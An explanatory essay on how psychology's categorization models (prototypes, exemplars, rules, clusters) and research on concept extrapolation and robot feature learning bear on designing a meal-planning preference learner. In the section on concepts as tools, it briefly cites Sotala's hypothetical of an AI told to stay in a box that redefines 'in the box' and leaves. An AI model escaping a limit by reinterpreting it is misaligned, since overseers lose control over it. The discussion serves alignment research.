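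On both tests, people did best on the old photographs, next best on the near copies and worst on the ordinary new rocks. All three kinds were about equally far from the category averages, so a pure prototype model predicts no difference. Adding rote memory for old photographs, as in Smith and Minda's mixture, explains the advantage for those photographs but not for the near copies. To do better on the near copies, people must have generalized from particular rocks they remembered. On a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better, the exemplar model scored 39,952 on the immediate test, the mixture 41,090 and the pure prototype model 45,304. However, the exemplar model underestimated how well people did on ordinary new rocks. Nosofsky and colleagues suspect that their list of 13 rock features left out some that people had noticed.

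Exemplar theorists also have an answer to results that seem to require prototypes or rules. Nosofsky and Johansen argue that a single exemplar system can imitate both, because practice changes the attention weights and the sensitivity. If all the attention goes to one feature, the exemplar model behaves much like a rule about that feature. Nosofsky and other exemplar theorists also add a parameter γ, which raises each category's total similarity to a power and so makes responses more decisive. With totals of 3 and 2, the model chooses the first category 60% of the time if γ is 1 and 84% if γ is 4. Devraj and colleagues found that their main conclusions held against a version with this parameter.

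This flexibility makes the exemplar model hard to refute, but I don't think a designer has to wait until researchers settle which model is right. There is good evidence from the near copies that particular cases matter, and from the exceptions that people kept misfiling that they can ignore such cases for some time.

### Rules with exceptions, and clusters

A third group of theories gives rules a larger role. In the rule-plus-exception model, which Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley proposed in 1994, people try a simple rule first and memorise the items that break it. "Tuna is fine unless it's half done" would cover three of the four dishes, leaving the dry one as an exception. Simple rules without exceptions describe people's behaviour poorly. Smith and Minda tried every one-letter and two-letter rule on their students' answers, and even the best had about twice the prototype model's error.

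People who have a rule don't always rely on it alone. *Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule* examines how a remembered item can influence someone's judgment even when a rule is enough to classify the new item, and suggests that this happens only when the two items look very similar. *Are there representational shifts during category learning?* (2002) tracked how individuals classified new items as they learned, and found that they generalized in different ways from the same training. Even Nosofsky, the leading advocate of exemplar models, had by 2022 co-written a "mixed exemplar and logical-rule-based account" of how people generalize to items far from those they trained on, according to *Robert M. Nosofsky's home page*.

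Clustering models can represent a category with any number of clusters, from a single average (a prototype) to a separate cluster for every item (a set of exemplars). The best known is SUSTAIN, which Love, Medin and Gureckis published in 2004. It starts with one cluster and adds another when the existing ones give the wrong answer for a new item. Items that fit an existing cluster shift its centre slightly.

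A simplified version of this procedure classifies all four tuna dishes correctly if the verdicts arrive in order of cooking time. Each dish's verdict differs from that of the nearest cluster, so the planner forms four clusters. But if the two liked dishes come first, they merge into one cluster centred on 5 minutes, and the half-done tuna then falls at its centre. A designer can avoid this by keeping the original verdicts and periodically recomputing the clusters.

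Clusters matter most when a category is scattered, as some real categories are. Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues, in *On Learning Natural-Science Categories That Violate the Family-Resemblance Principle*, found that igneous, metamorphic and sedimentary rocks don't form three compact groups by appearance. People learned scattered categories better when they were taught the subtypes at the same time, but they learned compact categories better when they were taught the broad categories alone. By analogy, if a user's verdicts on tuna are scattered, a planner should ask about raw and well-done tuna separately, even if the user would normally just say "tuna".

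### When the features matter more than the model

Most of these experiments used items with a few features that the researchers had chosen. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) used photographs instead in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*. They collected 511,400 judgments from 2,570 people, who sorted 10,000 small images into ten categories such as cat, deer and truck. They then described each image in five ways, from raw pixels to the internal features of two neural networks trained to recognise these categories, and ran prototype and exemplar models on each description.

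The choice of features affected the predictions much more than the choice of model. Both kinds of model predicted people's judgments well with features from the recognition networks and poorly with the other three descriptions. Within each description, the more flexible prototype models did about as well as the exemplar model. Both kinds of model improved on the recognition network's own output mainly for ambiguous images, where people disagreed.

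The tuna example shows how this can happen. Suppose the two dishes the user liked came with sauce and the two they disliked came without. The planner adds sauce as a second feature, coded 10 if present and 0 if absent. Each feature has a weight of ½ and c is 2, so a minute in the pan counts as much as before. The liked average is now (5, 10) and the disliked average is (10, 0). The prototype model classifies all four dishes correctly and gives the plain half-done tuna a 1% chance of being liked, just as the exemplar model did.

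Both models give a better than 99% chance that the user will like half-done tuna *with* sauce. If the sauce was a coincidence and the user simply hates half-done tuna, both are badly wrong, and switching between them won't help.

Battleday and colleagues' simulations support the same conclusion. For complicated categories described by a few features, exemplar models outperformed prototype models as the number of examples grew. With many features, the two did equally well, because there are more ways to draw a simple boundary between categories. The recognition networks could have biased the comparison towards prototypes, since their training pushes each category to one side of a simple boundary. But prototype models were also competitive on raw pixels, where no training had separated the categories in advance.

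Nosofsky and colleagues raised two further objections to an earlier version of the study. The best prototype models had ten times as many adjustable parameters in their distance measure as the exemplar model, and nobody knew which cats and trucks the participants had seen in their lives. The first objection is weaker against the published version, where a prototype model with about as many parameters as the exemplar model also did comparably well. The second objection still holds and would apply equally to a meal planner, which doesn't know what its user ate before installing the app.

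### Whether language models keep typicality

Many planners will get their features from a language model, which represents each word as a long list of numbers called an embedding. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the embeddings in more than 40 models with classic data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, including ratings that Rosch published in 1973 and 1975.

The models' categories matched people's moderately well. When the researchers sorted the embeddings into clusters, agreement peaked at about 0.55 on average, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. BERT-large, an old model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, scoring as high as or higher than models a hundred times its size.

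The models matched people much less well on typicality. If a model's embeddings reflected typicality, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the rank correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2, though BERT reached 0.38. The layers that best separated the categories matched the typicality ratings less well than the input layer did.

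This is a warning for designers who feed embeddings straight into a similarity formula. A planner built that way might sort foods into sensible groups and still predict poorly which fish people think of when they say "fish". The result is weaker evidence about how a model would answer if someone asked it to rate how typical different fish are, because the main test used embeddings from the input layer, before the network has processed any context. The method also needs access to a model's internals, so Shani and colleagues couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, and the largest model they tested had 72 billion parameters. A planner built on one of the much stronger models of late 2026 could ask the model for typicality ratings directly instead of using embeddings.

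Shani and colleagues also concluded that language models compress information more efficiently than people do. Their score for each set of categories was the sum of the information needed to specify the groups and the spread of the items within them, and a lower score counted as more efficient. But the clustering method they used on the models minimises that spread, which gave the models' clusters an advantage over human categories. I put less weight on this finding than on the typicality result.

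### Building each one into a preference model

A designer who uses a linear reward function has already chosen something very like a prototype model. If similarity falls with the *squared* distance, the logarithm of the odds that the user likes x is

log [P(liked) / P(disliked)] = −c‖x − p₁‖² + c‖x − p₂‖² = 2c(p₁ − p₂)·x + constant

The x² terms cancel, which leaves a weighted sum of features with θ = 2c(p₁ − p₂). For the tuna, p₁ − p₂ is 5 − 10, so the weight on cooking time is negative. Every extra minute lowers the score, so the planner ranks half-done tuna above well-done.

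Exemplars correspond to kernel methods, which score a new item by its similarity to stored ones:

R(x) = Σ aᵢ s(x, xᵢ)

The similarity function s is the kernel, and aᵢ is the weight of stored dish i. If liked dishes get +1 and disliked dishes −1, tuna scores −0.99 at 5 minutes and +0.99 at 10. A nearest-neighbour method is cruder and uses only the few closest dishes. Researchers have also tried kernels on moral judgments.

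Rules correspond to written principles, such as "never serve raw fish", which a program or a language model can apply directly. A language model could also use all three forms at once. The user's past verdicts would serve as exemplars, and a short summary of their tastes would serve roughly as a prototype.

| Form | Engineering counterpart | Data needed | What happens to an exception | How to inspect it |
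|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Linear score | Enough choices to set one weight per feature | The other dishes outvote it | Read the weights, if the features have names |
| Exemplars | Kernel or nearest neighbours | A past verdict near each new dish | It counts at once, even if it was a mistake | Look up the dishes behind a prediction |
| Clusters | Several averages per category | A few verdicts per cluster | It can start a new cluster | Look at a typical dish from each cluster |
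| Rule | Written principle | None, if the user states it | Someone has to write it in | Read the rule |

Prototypes are the better choice at first because they need less data. With 20 features, a linear score has 20 weights to estimate, and each choice the user makes helps to estimate several of them. An exemplar model has little evidence to use when a new dish resembles none of the stored dishes. If the new dish is equally far from all of them, the formula returns the proportion of stored dishes that the user liked, which may mostly reflect what the planner chose to offer.

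Exemplars handle exceptions better, but they can give too much weight to a single refusal. If a user refuses mackerel once because they have a cold, the stored refusal can suppress every similar dish. The same refusal would barely change the weights in a linear score. The planner could ask for a reason when a refusal contradicts its prediction, and store the dish as an exception only if the reason is about the food.

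Inspecting these models can be harder than it seems. A person can understand a weight of −2 on "contains fish" but not several hundred weights on the internal features of a neural network. An exemplar model can at least show the user the past example behind a decision, such as the half-done tuna from March that led it to withhold a new recipe. Rules are the easiest to read, but someone has to decide what they cover. "No raw fish" doesn't specify whether smoked salmon counts, and a planner will probably decide by comparing it with clearer cases, which means using prototypes or exemplars again.

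None of the experiments settles which form best describes people's preferences. In most of them, a computer told participants which answers were correct, but there is no correct answer about whether a diner should like raw tuna. For a new user, a linear score over named features is a sensible start, provided the planner also stores every verdict the user gives. If the score keeps failing to match those verdicts, the designer should first look for a missing feature, then add exemplars or clusters if none turns up. An allergy should be a rule from the start, because the other methods would learn about it only after the user had refused the food or reacted to it.

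## Categories that depend on goals and values

A user who becomes pregnant may stop eating tuna and swordfish because of the mercury, and raw eggs and unpasteurised soft cheese because of the risk of infection, but keep eating salmon. No level of the taxonomy covers exactly the foods this user avoids. "Tuna" leaves out the cheese, and "fish" wrongly includes the salmon. The user may also want to eat all of these foods again in a few months.

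The classic experiments on naming offer little help with such lists, because the researchers chose things that fit neatly into taxonomies. Rosch and colleagues left out "food" and kept an object only if five judges all gave it the same single broader category. They dropped vegetables, toys, weapons and snakes after the first round of selection because fewer than three members of each category met this condition and a similar one about narrower names. This was sensible for studying taxonomies, but people also have preferences about food, actions, events and purposes, so a designer needs to know how people categorize things that don't fit neatly.

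### Categories that people build for a purpose

Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, studied categories that people form to achieve a goal. One of his examples is "things to take from one's home during a fire", which includes children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. These have few features in common, and the dog is much more like other mammals than like a stereo. Category utility, which measures how well a category predicts features in general, would probably give this category a low score, even though it is the one that matters to someone in a burning house.

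Barsalou gave people sets of six items and asked them to pick out the members of categories such as "ways to make friends" and "things that could fall on your head", then rank all six by how good an example each was. He found that some members of these categories are better examples than others, and that the differences are as marked as they are for fruit or furniture. These categories differ from familiar ones mainly in how strongly people associate them with their members in memory. Seeing a dog makes people think of the category "animal" but not "things to save from a fire".

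Goal-based categories also differ in what makes a member a good example. Barsalou reported in 1985 that closeness to an ideal predicted how typical a member was of these categories, but resemblance to the other members did not. The entry on ad hoc categories in OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, defines an ideal as a feature that a member should have if it is to serve the goal as well as possible. For "foods to eat on a diet", the ideal is zero calories, even though almost all foods have some.

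This affects the choice of model. Suppose a dieter liked three lunches of 300, 400 and 500 calories. A planner that ranks dishes by their closeness to the average liked lunch will put a 400-calorie dish above a 150-calorie one, even though the 150-calorie dish is the better diet food. If the dieter also refused lunches averaging 900 calories, a linear score avoids this mistake, because it gives calories a negative weight and so keeps rising as they fall. But it would also rank a glass of water above all three lunches the dieter liked. Having few calories is ideal only for dieting, and the dieter has other goals, such as not being hungry in the afternoon.

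Typicality and preference are more closely related in goal-derived categories than in a category like dogs, where a typical member need not be anyone's favourite. Goal-derived categories include ad hoc categories and those that have become familiar through use. According to OECS, their more typical members are generally more useful, and products become more desirable to consumers as they approach the ideal for their type. So a user who names a good example of a quick dinner has probably revealed more about their tastes than one who names a good example of a fish. Ideals also influence some ordinary taxonomic categories. For example, how typical people consider a vegetable depends partly on how nutritious it is.

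A designer can't list goal-derived categories in advance, because there are indefinitely many. People seem to build them when they need them. In an OECS example, someone in Glasgow planning a holiday leaves the destination blank at first, requires that it be reachable by train, and prefers as few stops as possible. That yields Inverness, London, Brussels and Paris. A planner could do the same for "dinner on a night when the children have football" by storing the requirements and working out the dishes each time.

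Users may also reveal such categories through their phrasing. Linguists can find ad hoc categories in text by looking for lists and vague endings such as "and stuff" or "or whatever". A user who types "no tuna, brie, that kind of stuff" probably has a purpose in mind, and the planner would do better to ask about it than to search for the narrowest food group that contains both.

### One food in several categories

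Foods also belong to several familiar categories at once. *Food for thought* (Ross and Murphy, 1999) reports seven studies of how people organise them. When people sorted foods, they mostly grouped them by kind, such as meats and vegetables, but also to some extent by the situation in which they eat them, such as breakfast foods and snacks. Categories based on situation came to mind less readily than those based on kind, but more readily than newly invented ones. People used both kind and situation to draw conclusions about foods, and which was more useful depended on the conclusion.

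Even children choose between categories in this way. *Effects of Experience on Relational Inferences in Children* (Coley, Vitkin and colleagues, 2005) describes an earlier finding that seven-year-olds expect foods of the same kind to share a biochemical property and foods from the same situation to share a situational one. In their own study, Coley and colleagues asked 151 children in Massachusetts about animals and plants. A child might learn that pelicans have a certain sickness, or a certain substance inside them, and then choose whether blue jays or humpback whales have it too. Blue jays are also birds, while whales share the pelican's habitat. Over 16 such questions, children chose the ecological match (here, the whale) 10.0 times on average for a sickness and 5.9 times for a substance. Rural children chose it for sickness more often than urban children did, but the two groups hardly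 differed on substances.

If dislikes work similarly, a person's reason for refusing a dish should be a better predictor of what else they will refuse than the dish's name. Someone who refuses a bagel because of the gluten will refuse other breads, and someone who refuses it because they never eat before noon will also refuse porridge in the morning.

Leaving the user to sort this out may not be enough. *Induction with cross-classified categories* (Murphy and Ross, 1999) reports six experiments on how people draw conclusions about foods that belong to more than one category. Hayes, Kurniawan and Newell (2011) summarise the result as some evidence that people combine categories, but only when the instructions and procedure encouraged them to. A user who has just answered a question about bread may therefore think only about bread. If the user refuses a bagel, a planner could ask one question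 about another bread and one about another breakfast food.

### Events and actions

Many preferences are about events rather than objects. A user might not want the planner to suggest recipes during a meeting, or might enjoy cooking with friends but hate cooking for them. To ask about such preferences, a designer needs words for events, and there is some evidence that events have a basic level too.

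Rifkin (1985), in *Evidence of a basic level in event taxonomies*, built nine taxonomies of events from people's own answers, then had participants list attributes at three levels. They listed significantly more attributes at the middle level than at the top, but not significantly more at the bottom than at the middle. Chairs and kitchen chairs had shown the same pattern. Participants listed relatively more features of the people and actions involved for the broadest categories, and concrete features of the event for the narrower ones.

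People also tend to use middle-level terms to name short stories about routine social events, and they recognise an action as part of an event most quickly when the event has a middle-level name. But unlike with objects, people judge the broadest event categories to be the most distinct from one another, and the levels are less stable. Middle-level event words are still a reasonable default for a question, as long as the designer doesn't assume that everyone divides an evening into the same events.

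### When a new case splits an old concept

All of this is compatible with learning concepts first, if the designer learns enough of them. The AI safety educator Robert Miles argues that learning concepts first can't work in general. His post *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* came out of conversations with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Adam Shimi. It is a reply to ELK (eliciting latent knowledge), a proposal to train an AI to answer questions about its plans truthfully. One aim of ELK is to avoid teaching the AI what people value. The AI would learn only people's concepts, from factual questions such as whether a diamond is still on its pedestal, and people would judge the plans themselves.

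The post objects that a plan could lead to situations very unlike any in the training questions. People change their concepts when they face something strange enough, and how they change them depends on what they care about. The training questions are designed to leave out what people care about, so an AI could learn everyone's present concepts perfectly and still fail to predict how people would extend them.

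Fish grown from cells in a tank is a mild example. Before it existed, the answers in the three columns below always matched, at least for dishes on an ordinary menu.

| Dish | Contains fish flesh? | Did someone kill a fish for it? | Risky for someone with a fish allergy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grilled salmon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bean salad | No | No | No |
| Salmon grown from cells | Yes | No | Yes |

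Suppose one user objects to killing fish, another is allergic to fish and a third hates the taste. They would all give the same answers if asked "Is this fish?" about a million ordinary dishes, and a planner could learn to predict every answer. But the planner couldn't use those answers to distinguish the three users, who may disagree about cultured salmon. The first may decide that it isn't fish in the sense that matters, while the other two still want to avoid it.

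A defender of concepts first could reply that the planner doesn't need to decide whether the new dish is fish. It can report the answer in each column and let users apply their own values. That works here because people already have the concepts of killing and allergy. But the new salmon also differs from the old in many other ways. It has never had a skeleton, it comes from a different town, and making it may use more electricity. A planner has to choose which differences to mention, and the right choice depends on what users care about. So the objection still holds in a weaker form, because a designer can collect accurate descriptions without knowing anyone's values but can't tell which ones are worth showing to a user.

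The post offers no proof or experiment, although it mentions that Flint was working towards proving related claims. It also concerns situations far from the training data, which a planner for an ordinary canteen may not encounter for years.

### Concepts as tools

Sotala (2015), in *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts*, suggests why values would influence which concepts people form. On his account, the brain learns which situations lead to rewards and forms concepts that group situations by those rewards. He points to a DeepMind program that learned to play the video game Space Invaders. The program's internal representations of screens with similar expected scores were close together, even when some of the screens looked quite different. He adds that some concepts come from curiosity, or from patterns that people pick up without any reward.

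Sotala's historical example is the airplane. American law traditionally held that a landowner also owned the space above the land, up to an indefinite height. Once people could fly, this rule would have let any landowner block a flight route, and the law changed. Sotala guesses that people weighed the small harm to landowners against the benefits of flight. They had a new factor to consider, height, and used their existing values to decide how it should affect the concept of ownership.

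An AI that learns concepts people lack could create the same problem in reverse. Sotala imagines a two-dimensional world whose inhabitants have declared a rectangle off limits. If they discover a third dimension, their rule doesn't specify whether someone may pass over the rectangle. Similarly, an AI told to stay in a box might learn enough physics that "in the box" no longer has a clear meaning, and might leave without breaking the rule as it now understands it.

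Physicists don't jump out of windows when they learn that location is poorly defined in quantum mechanics. Sotala thinks this is because their rewards still depend on ordinary experiences such as hunger and pain, which stay the same whatever theory they adopt. He suggests defining an AI's rewards in terms of its old model of the world, so that it would revise its concepts in whatever way best served those rewards, but he had not worked out how to do this rigorously. For a meal planner, the closest equivalent to hunger is the user's reaction to the food. If a user has sent salmon back, the planner should never override that reaction because it has adopted a new way of classifying salmon.

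### Generating several extensions and choosing among them

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has tried to make extending concepts an engineering task. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he uses "model splintering" for what happens when the concepts behind a goal break down, and "concept extrapolation" for extending the goal past that point. Sometimes a concept has only one plausible extension, as when someone paints a car a new colour, but it can have several. The old idea of temperature, he says, has led both to a precise quantity in physics and to the study of how hot or cold people feel.

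His main example is an AI that gets rewards for pictures of smiling people. In training, every picture of a smiling person has "happy" written on it, and every other picture has "sad". The face and the text predict the rewards equally well until the AI sees a smiling person in a picture labeled "sad". At that point, it should generate several possible meanings of its reward, including one based on faces and one based on text, rather than silently picking one.

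There could be far too many candidate features. A picture of one handwritten zero above another contains hundreds of curves, any of which might distinguish it from a pair of ones. Armstrong proposes using new, unlabelled data to solve this. If pictures of a zero above a one start to appear, the top and bottom digits are the features that vary independently, and the system can ignore the individual curves.

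The same method would suit the cultured salmon example. From menus alone, the planner would learn that a dish can now contain fish flesh without anyone having killed a fish, before any user had reacted to it. It could then build two reward functions that fit a user's past refusals equally well, notice that they score the new dish differently, and ask the user about it.

Armstrong's group has published a test of this ability for images. Armstrong lists several ways of choosing among candidates, including human feedback, simplicity and people's preferences about their own preferences, and says that nobody yet knows which will work best. He also thinks that whether human values can be extended is mainly a question for experiment, since no theory shows that it must succeed or must fail. Human feedback is the obvious choice for a meal planner, but it is harder to rely on when the AI is about to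 do something irreversible or when the people it asks don't understand the question.

### Learning concepts and values together

If each depends on the other, a system could estimate both at once, as the joint model did in the maze study. But that model compared only two construals, and a planner would have to consider many more possible purposes. Reddy and colleagues also usually found joint learning too difficult in practice.

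Information about how a person's values relate to one another could shorten the list. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that people value most things because of what they lead to, so a system can infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. His example is a stranger's attitude to finding a scorpion in the bedroom. Anyone can predict it without having seen the stranger near a scorpion, because most people value their health. He writes the value of an outcome o as

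V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake and each xᵢ is something that o might affect. The impact on x is the expected value of x happening or not happening if o occurs, minus the same quantity if o doesn't occur.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the pregnant user gets 2 points of enjoyment from any fish dish and gives "too much mercury" a value of −10. Her chance of getting too much is 10% if she eats no fish and 50% if she eats tuna every week. The impact of the added risk is −10 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.1 = −4, so tuna's total value is 2 − 4 = −2. After the pregnancy, she still dislikes the risk but gives "too much mercury" a value of only −2.

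| Fish, eaten weekly | Chance of too much mercury | Value during pregnancy | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon | 10% | +2 | +2 |
| Tuna | 50% | −2 | +1.2 |
| Swordfish | 90% | −6 | +0.4 |

The planner never has to store the category "fish to avoid", which appears and disappears as one number changes. It can also rule out swordfish for a pregnant user without any record of her refusing it. Any recent language model could fill in most of this category if told that she is pregnant. The planner is missing her goal, and guessing it aloud from a few refusals might cause real distress, so it would be better to ask a neutral question about the reason for the refusals.

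De Font-Reaulx makes a philosophical argument and reports no experiment on value learning. He cites neuroscience to support the idea that people compute expected values, but that doesn't establish that their stated reasons form a tidy hierarchy. His method also requires knowing the user's beliefs. If she thinks salmon is high in mercury, her refusals will reflect that belief, and the designer must decide whether to serve the preference she has or the one she would have with better information. De Font-Reaulx leaves that question open.

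### Alternating between the two

A less demanding plan is to start with ordinary concepts, fit the user's preferences to them, and revise the concepts wherever the predictions fail. This assumes that failures are noticeable and do little harm. For example, the planner that has "tuna" and "animal" but not "fish" overestimates how often a user who avoids fish will pick salmon and underestimates how often they will pick chicken. If it keeps offering both, these opposite errors strongly suggest that it needs a concept to separate them.

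But it gives both dishes less than even odds, so it might stop offering either. It would then get no more errors that could prompt a revision. Alternating requires some deliberate exploration, such as including an occasional chicken dish among the options, so it isn't suitable for allergies. There is little direct evidence of how well alternating works with real users. The two-stage method of Reddy and colleagues is encouraging, but it starts from a goal that the researchers already know.

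### Whether different learners converge

The natural abstraction hypothesis, like an idea Sotala discussed in 2015, holds that many kinds of learner will arrive at the same groupings. Its best-known advocate is John Wentworth, who took part in the conversations behind Miles's post. If the hypothesis is true, a designer could learn the available concepts without first learning anyone's values.

Advocates accept that values matter. An alien with no interest in the surface of the Earth would have no concept of a tree. But they expect any learner who does group such things to arrive at trees, because there is no smooth range of slightly different concepts to choose from. On this view, values only affect which concepts a learner picks from a fixed set. A sceptic might compare concepts to a palette of 100 colours for reproducing a photograph. The best palette changes a little with the picture and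 with how errors are measured, so concepts should also shift a little with people's values. Advocates answer that small shifts are harmless. Different clustering methods disagree about the edges of clusters, but they usually find one of a few recognisable arrangements.

They also interpret the airplane case differently from Sotala. People are bad at writing definitions, and "everything above the land" may have been a poor definition of ownership even before airplanes exposed the problem. If only the definition was faulty, people who had agreed about every earlier case should mostly agree about the new one. But if their values shape the concept, they should disagree according to what they care about, as the three fish-avoiding users do.

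The evidence suggests that some concepts are shared across cultures and, to some extent, with language models. Itzaj Maya and Michigan participants both made their sharpest distinction just above the level of "oak", and language models group everyday things in moderately human ways. The same models are much worse at matching people's judgments of how typical something is of its category, and some concepts differ even between people who share an environment. Traditional Pacific navigators track a voyage by the position of a reference island, which is sometimes imaginary. Some anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge.

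Goal-derived categories are the clearest limit on the hypothesis. Learners could converge on "fish" because gills, fins and swimming go together. Children, stereos and blankets have very little in common, so a learner would have no reason to group them unless it knew they were things to save from a fire. In a related dispute among librarians, *Is an all-purpose classification possible?* (Gnoli, 2025) argues against a school that holds that every classification reflects some purpose and that none is superior to the others. Rice and bamboo, for example, belong together in some disciplines but not in others. According to the encyclopedia of ISKO, a society for the study of knowledge organisation, Gnoli's position is that one classification could serve all purposes equally well. Even if that is right, such a classification may not serve any particular user very well.

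### Which concepts to fix first

OECS distinguishes categories that cut across shared features to serve a goal from variation in how people represent a single category. Someone may picture a salmon differently at a river and at a fish counter while still counting the same things as salmon. So even if people never represent a category the same way twice, as some psychologists argue, a designer may still be able to specify which things belong to it.

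A designer can reasonably fix concepts such as ingredients, cooking methods, allergens, temperature and time in the pan before meeting any user. Their features occur together, people largely agree about them, and someone can check them without knowing what anyone likes. It helps to record them in more detail than the planner seems to need, because the planner can combine "tuna" and "salmon" later but can't separate dishes logged only as "fish".

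Breakfast foods and snacks are a middle case. A planner can start with what most people in a region eat and when, then adjust to a user who likes grilled fish for breakfast. It should not start with fixed meanings for words such as "healthy", "light" or "a proper dinner", because they depend on the user's goals and ideals. For these, the planner should store the purpose and any requirements, work out the list of dishes when it needs one, and check whether the purpose still applies, since pregnancies and most diets end.

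Even the first group can become unsafe to rely on, as the cultured salmon shows. As soon as features that used to occur together no longer do, the planner can keep its description of the ingredients but should treat it as unsettled whether the user's objection to "fish" applies. If the objection is due to an allergy, the planner should keep excluding the dish until this is settled.

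## Asking people for the concepts a system lacks

A designer can't specify every concept before meeting the user, so the system needs a way to get the rest from the user. Most methods come from robotics, where the usual example is an arm that carries a cup of coffee past someone's laptop. The robot may have no feature for the laptop, or it may track the distance to the laptop but lack information about how much that distance matters to the user. Researchers have dealt with these two gaps differently, and some of their methods require much more from the person than others.

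### What a good representation needs

In their survey of robot learning, Bobu and colleagues set four requirements for a robot's representation. The representation should capture everything the person cares about in the task and leave out everything else. People should be able to understand it and to teach it without much time or effort.

The two terms of the survey's measure ψ reflect the first two requirements, and the third requirement explains why the transformation F has to be linear. A robot might recover the person's features from its own through a very complicated transformation, but learning one would take a great many labelled examples. ψ does not measure whether people can understand the representation. According to the survey, they should be able to once the robot can translate its features into the person's, provided that someone also builds a way to display them.

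Teaching a robot named features takes effort, but a robot that learns from raw camera images can need thousands of demonstrations per task. In one of the few comparisons that measured alignment, features that people had taught one at a time produced about a third as much error as raw observations. This advantage disappeared when the features were noisy, so teaching a concept badly may be no better than not teaching it.

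### Teaching a feature from strong to weak

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, gave robots a way to notice that a feature is missing and to learn it from the user. Suppose the arm has features only for the cup's tilt and its height above the table. It carries the cup over a laptop, and the user pushes it to one side. The robot treats the push as a choice of a new path and assumes that

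P(path) ∝ e^(β·R(path))

R is the path's score under the robot's own features, and β is how closely the user's choices follow that score. The robot estimates β together with the feature weights. If even the best weights for tilt and height score the new path 1 point below the old one, the formula gives the user's choice a probability of 27% with β at 1 and 48% with β at 0.1, so the lower β fits better. When the estimate of β falls below a threshold the designer has set, the robot concludes that its features can't explain the push and asks the user to teach it a new one.

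The user teaches the feature by moving the robot's arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. For the laptop, this means starting with the cup right above it and drawing the arm away until the distance feels comfortable. The researchers call each such movement a feature trace. The feature's value should be higher at every earlier point on a trace than at every later one, so each pair of points provides a comparison. Traces in the robot experiments averaged 39 points, which gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs. Ten traces of that length give 7,410, plus 90 pairs that label all the starting points as about equally strong and all the end points as about equally weak. A small neural network learns the feature from these 7,500 comparisons. The robot then returns to the original push to set the new feature's weight.

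When an expert taught a real robot arm, the learned features became more accurate with more traces. The arm learned the hardest feature only roughly. That feature penalised hitting either of two objects and, more mildly, passing between them. Twelve people who didn't know the method then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features were much closer in accuracy to the expert's than to those of an untrained network. A robot using their features also learned the reward more accurately than a competing method did from an expert's full demonstrations on the physical arm.

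All twelve participants had a technical background, and the researchers had told them which feature to teach. But someone who pushes a robot away in annoyance may not know exactly what annoyed them. Bobu and colleagues also doubt that people could teach something as abstract as comfort this way, because it isn't obvious where to start the trace. In an extended version of the method, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the person teaches every feature one at a time, without waiting for a correction, and then demonstrates how to combine them. This suits a designer who already knows roughly what users care about.

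A meal planner could borrow the idea by asking a user to rank dishes by how strongly each has the quality the user disliked. Ranking five dishes, from grilled mackerel down to a bean salad, would give ten ordered pairs. This is far fewer than a trace gives, because food has no continuous path from fishy to not fishy.

The robot can also fail to ask when it should. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) describes "feature confusion", in which the features a robot already has explain a correction that was about a missing one. If the user's push happens to lower the cup as well as move it away from the laptop, the robot may conclude that the user wants the cup kept low. Richer representations make this more likely, because more features might fit by accident. A clumsy push can also cause the opposite mistake by fitting none of the robot's features, so that the user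 has to teach a concept the robot didn't need.

### Letting a language model pick the features

Describing a task takes less effort than moving a robot's arm. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, used a language model to turn a short instruction into a list of relevant features, in three steps:

1. Software describes the scene in words, listing each object with its colour and position.
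2. The language model reads the instruction and decides which kinds of object and which colours are relevant.
3. The software blanks out everything else in the image, and the robot learns from demonstrations that show only what remains.

In the experiments, the simulator supplied the descriptions and GPT-4 chose among them. The simulated world had 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures. For an instruction such as "bring me something to drink water out of", GPT-4 answered separate yes-or-no questions about whether the target could be a bowl, a pan, a heart and so on.

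The researchers tried this on 13 tasks with between 10 and 50 demonstrations each. Eighteen people also chose the features, once by writing the lists themselves and once by correcting GPT-4's. Robots that used GPT-4's lists did about as well as robots that used the handwritten ones, and both did better than robots that learned from the full image. Participants took significantly less time to correct GPT-4's lists than to write their own.

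Some of the saving probably comes from the format. A heart of any colour would satisfy "bring me the heart", so anyone writing that list by hand had to enter all 81 colours and textures. The handwritten lists are also an imperfect standard. The researchers' answer key for "a consonant with a warm color" left out the letter T, which GPT-4 included. GPT-4 made mistakes too, such as counting plain yellow as "multiple colors".

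The bigger limitation is that the list depends on what the user says. Someone who asks a robot to throw away a can may not think to mention that the robot should avoid the laptop on the way. The language model will then treat the laptop as irrelevant, and the robot will learn from images that don't show it.

### Inferring a preference from a change in behaviour

*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) looks for such unspoken preferences in the demonstrations. The system searches for two demonstrations of the same instruction in which the person moved quite differently, although the language model had identified the same relevant features in both. Something the person didn't mention must then have caused the difference. For example, the user may have walked the robot straight across a shirt on the floor but steered it around a drill.

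The system describes both scenes to the language model and asks what preference could explain the change. The model lists candidates with probabilities. If one stands out, the system adopts it and works out the relevant features again; otherwise, it asks the user. The researchers measure the spread of the probabilities by their entropy and set the threshold at 1. For example, candidates at 90%, 5% and 5% have an entropy of 0.57 bits, so the system goes ahead, while four equally likely candidates have 2 bits, so it asks.

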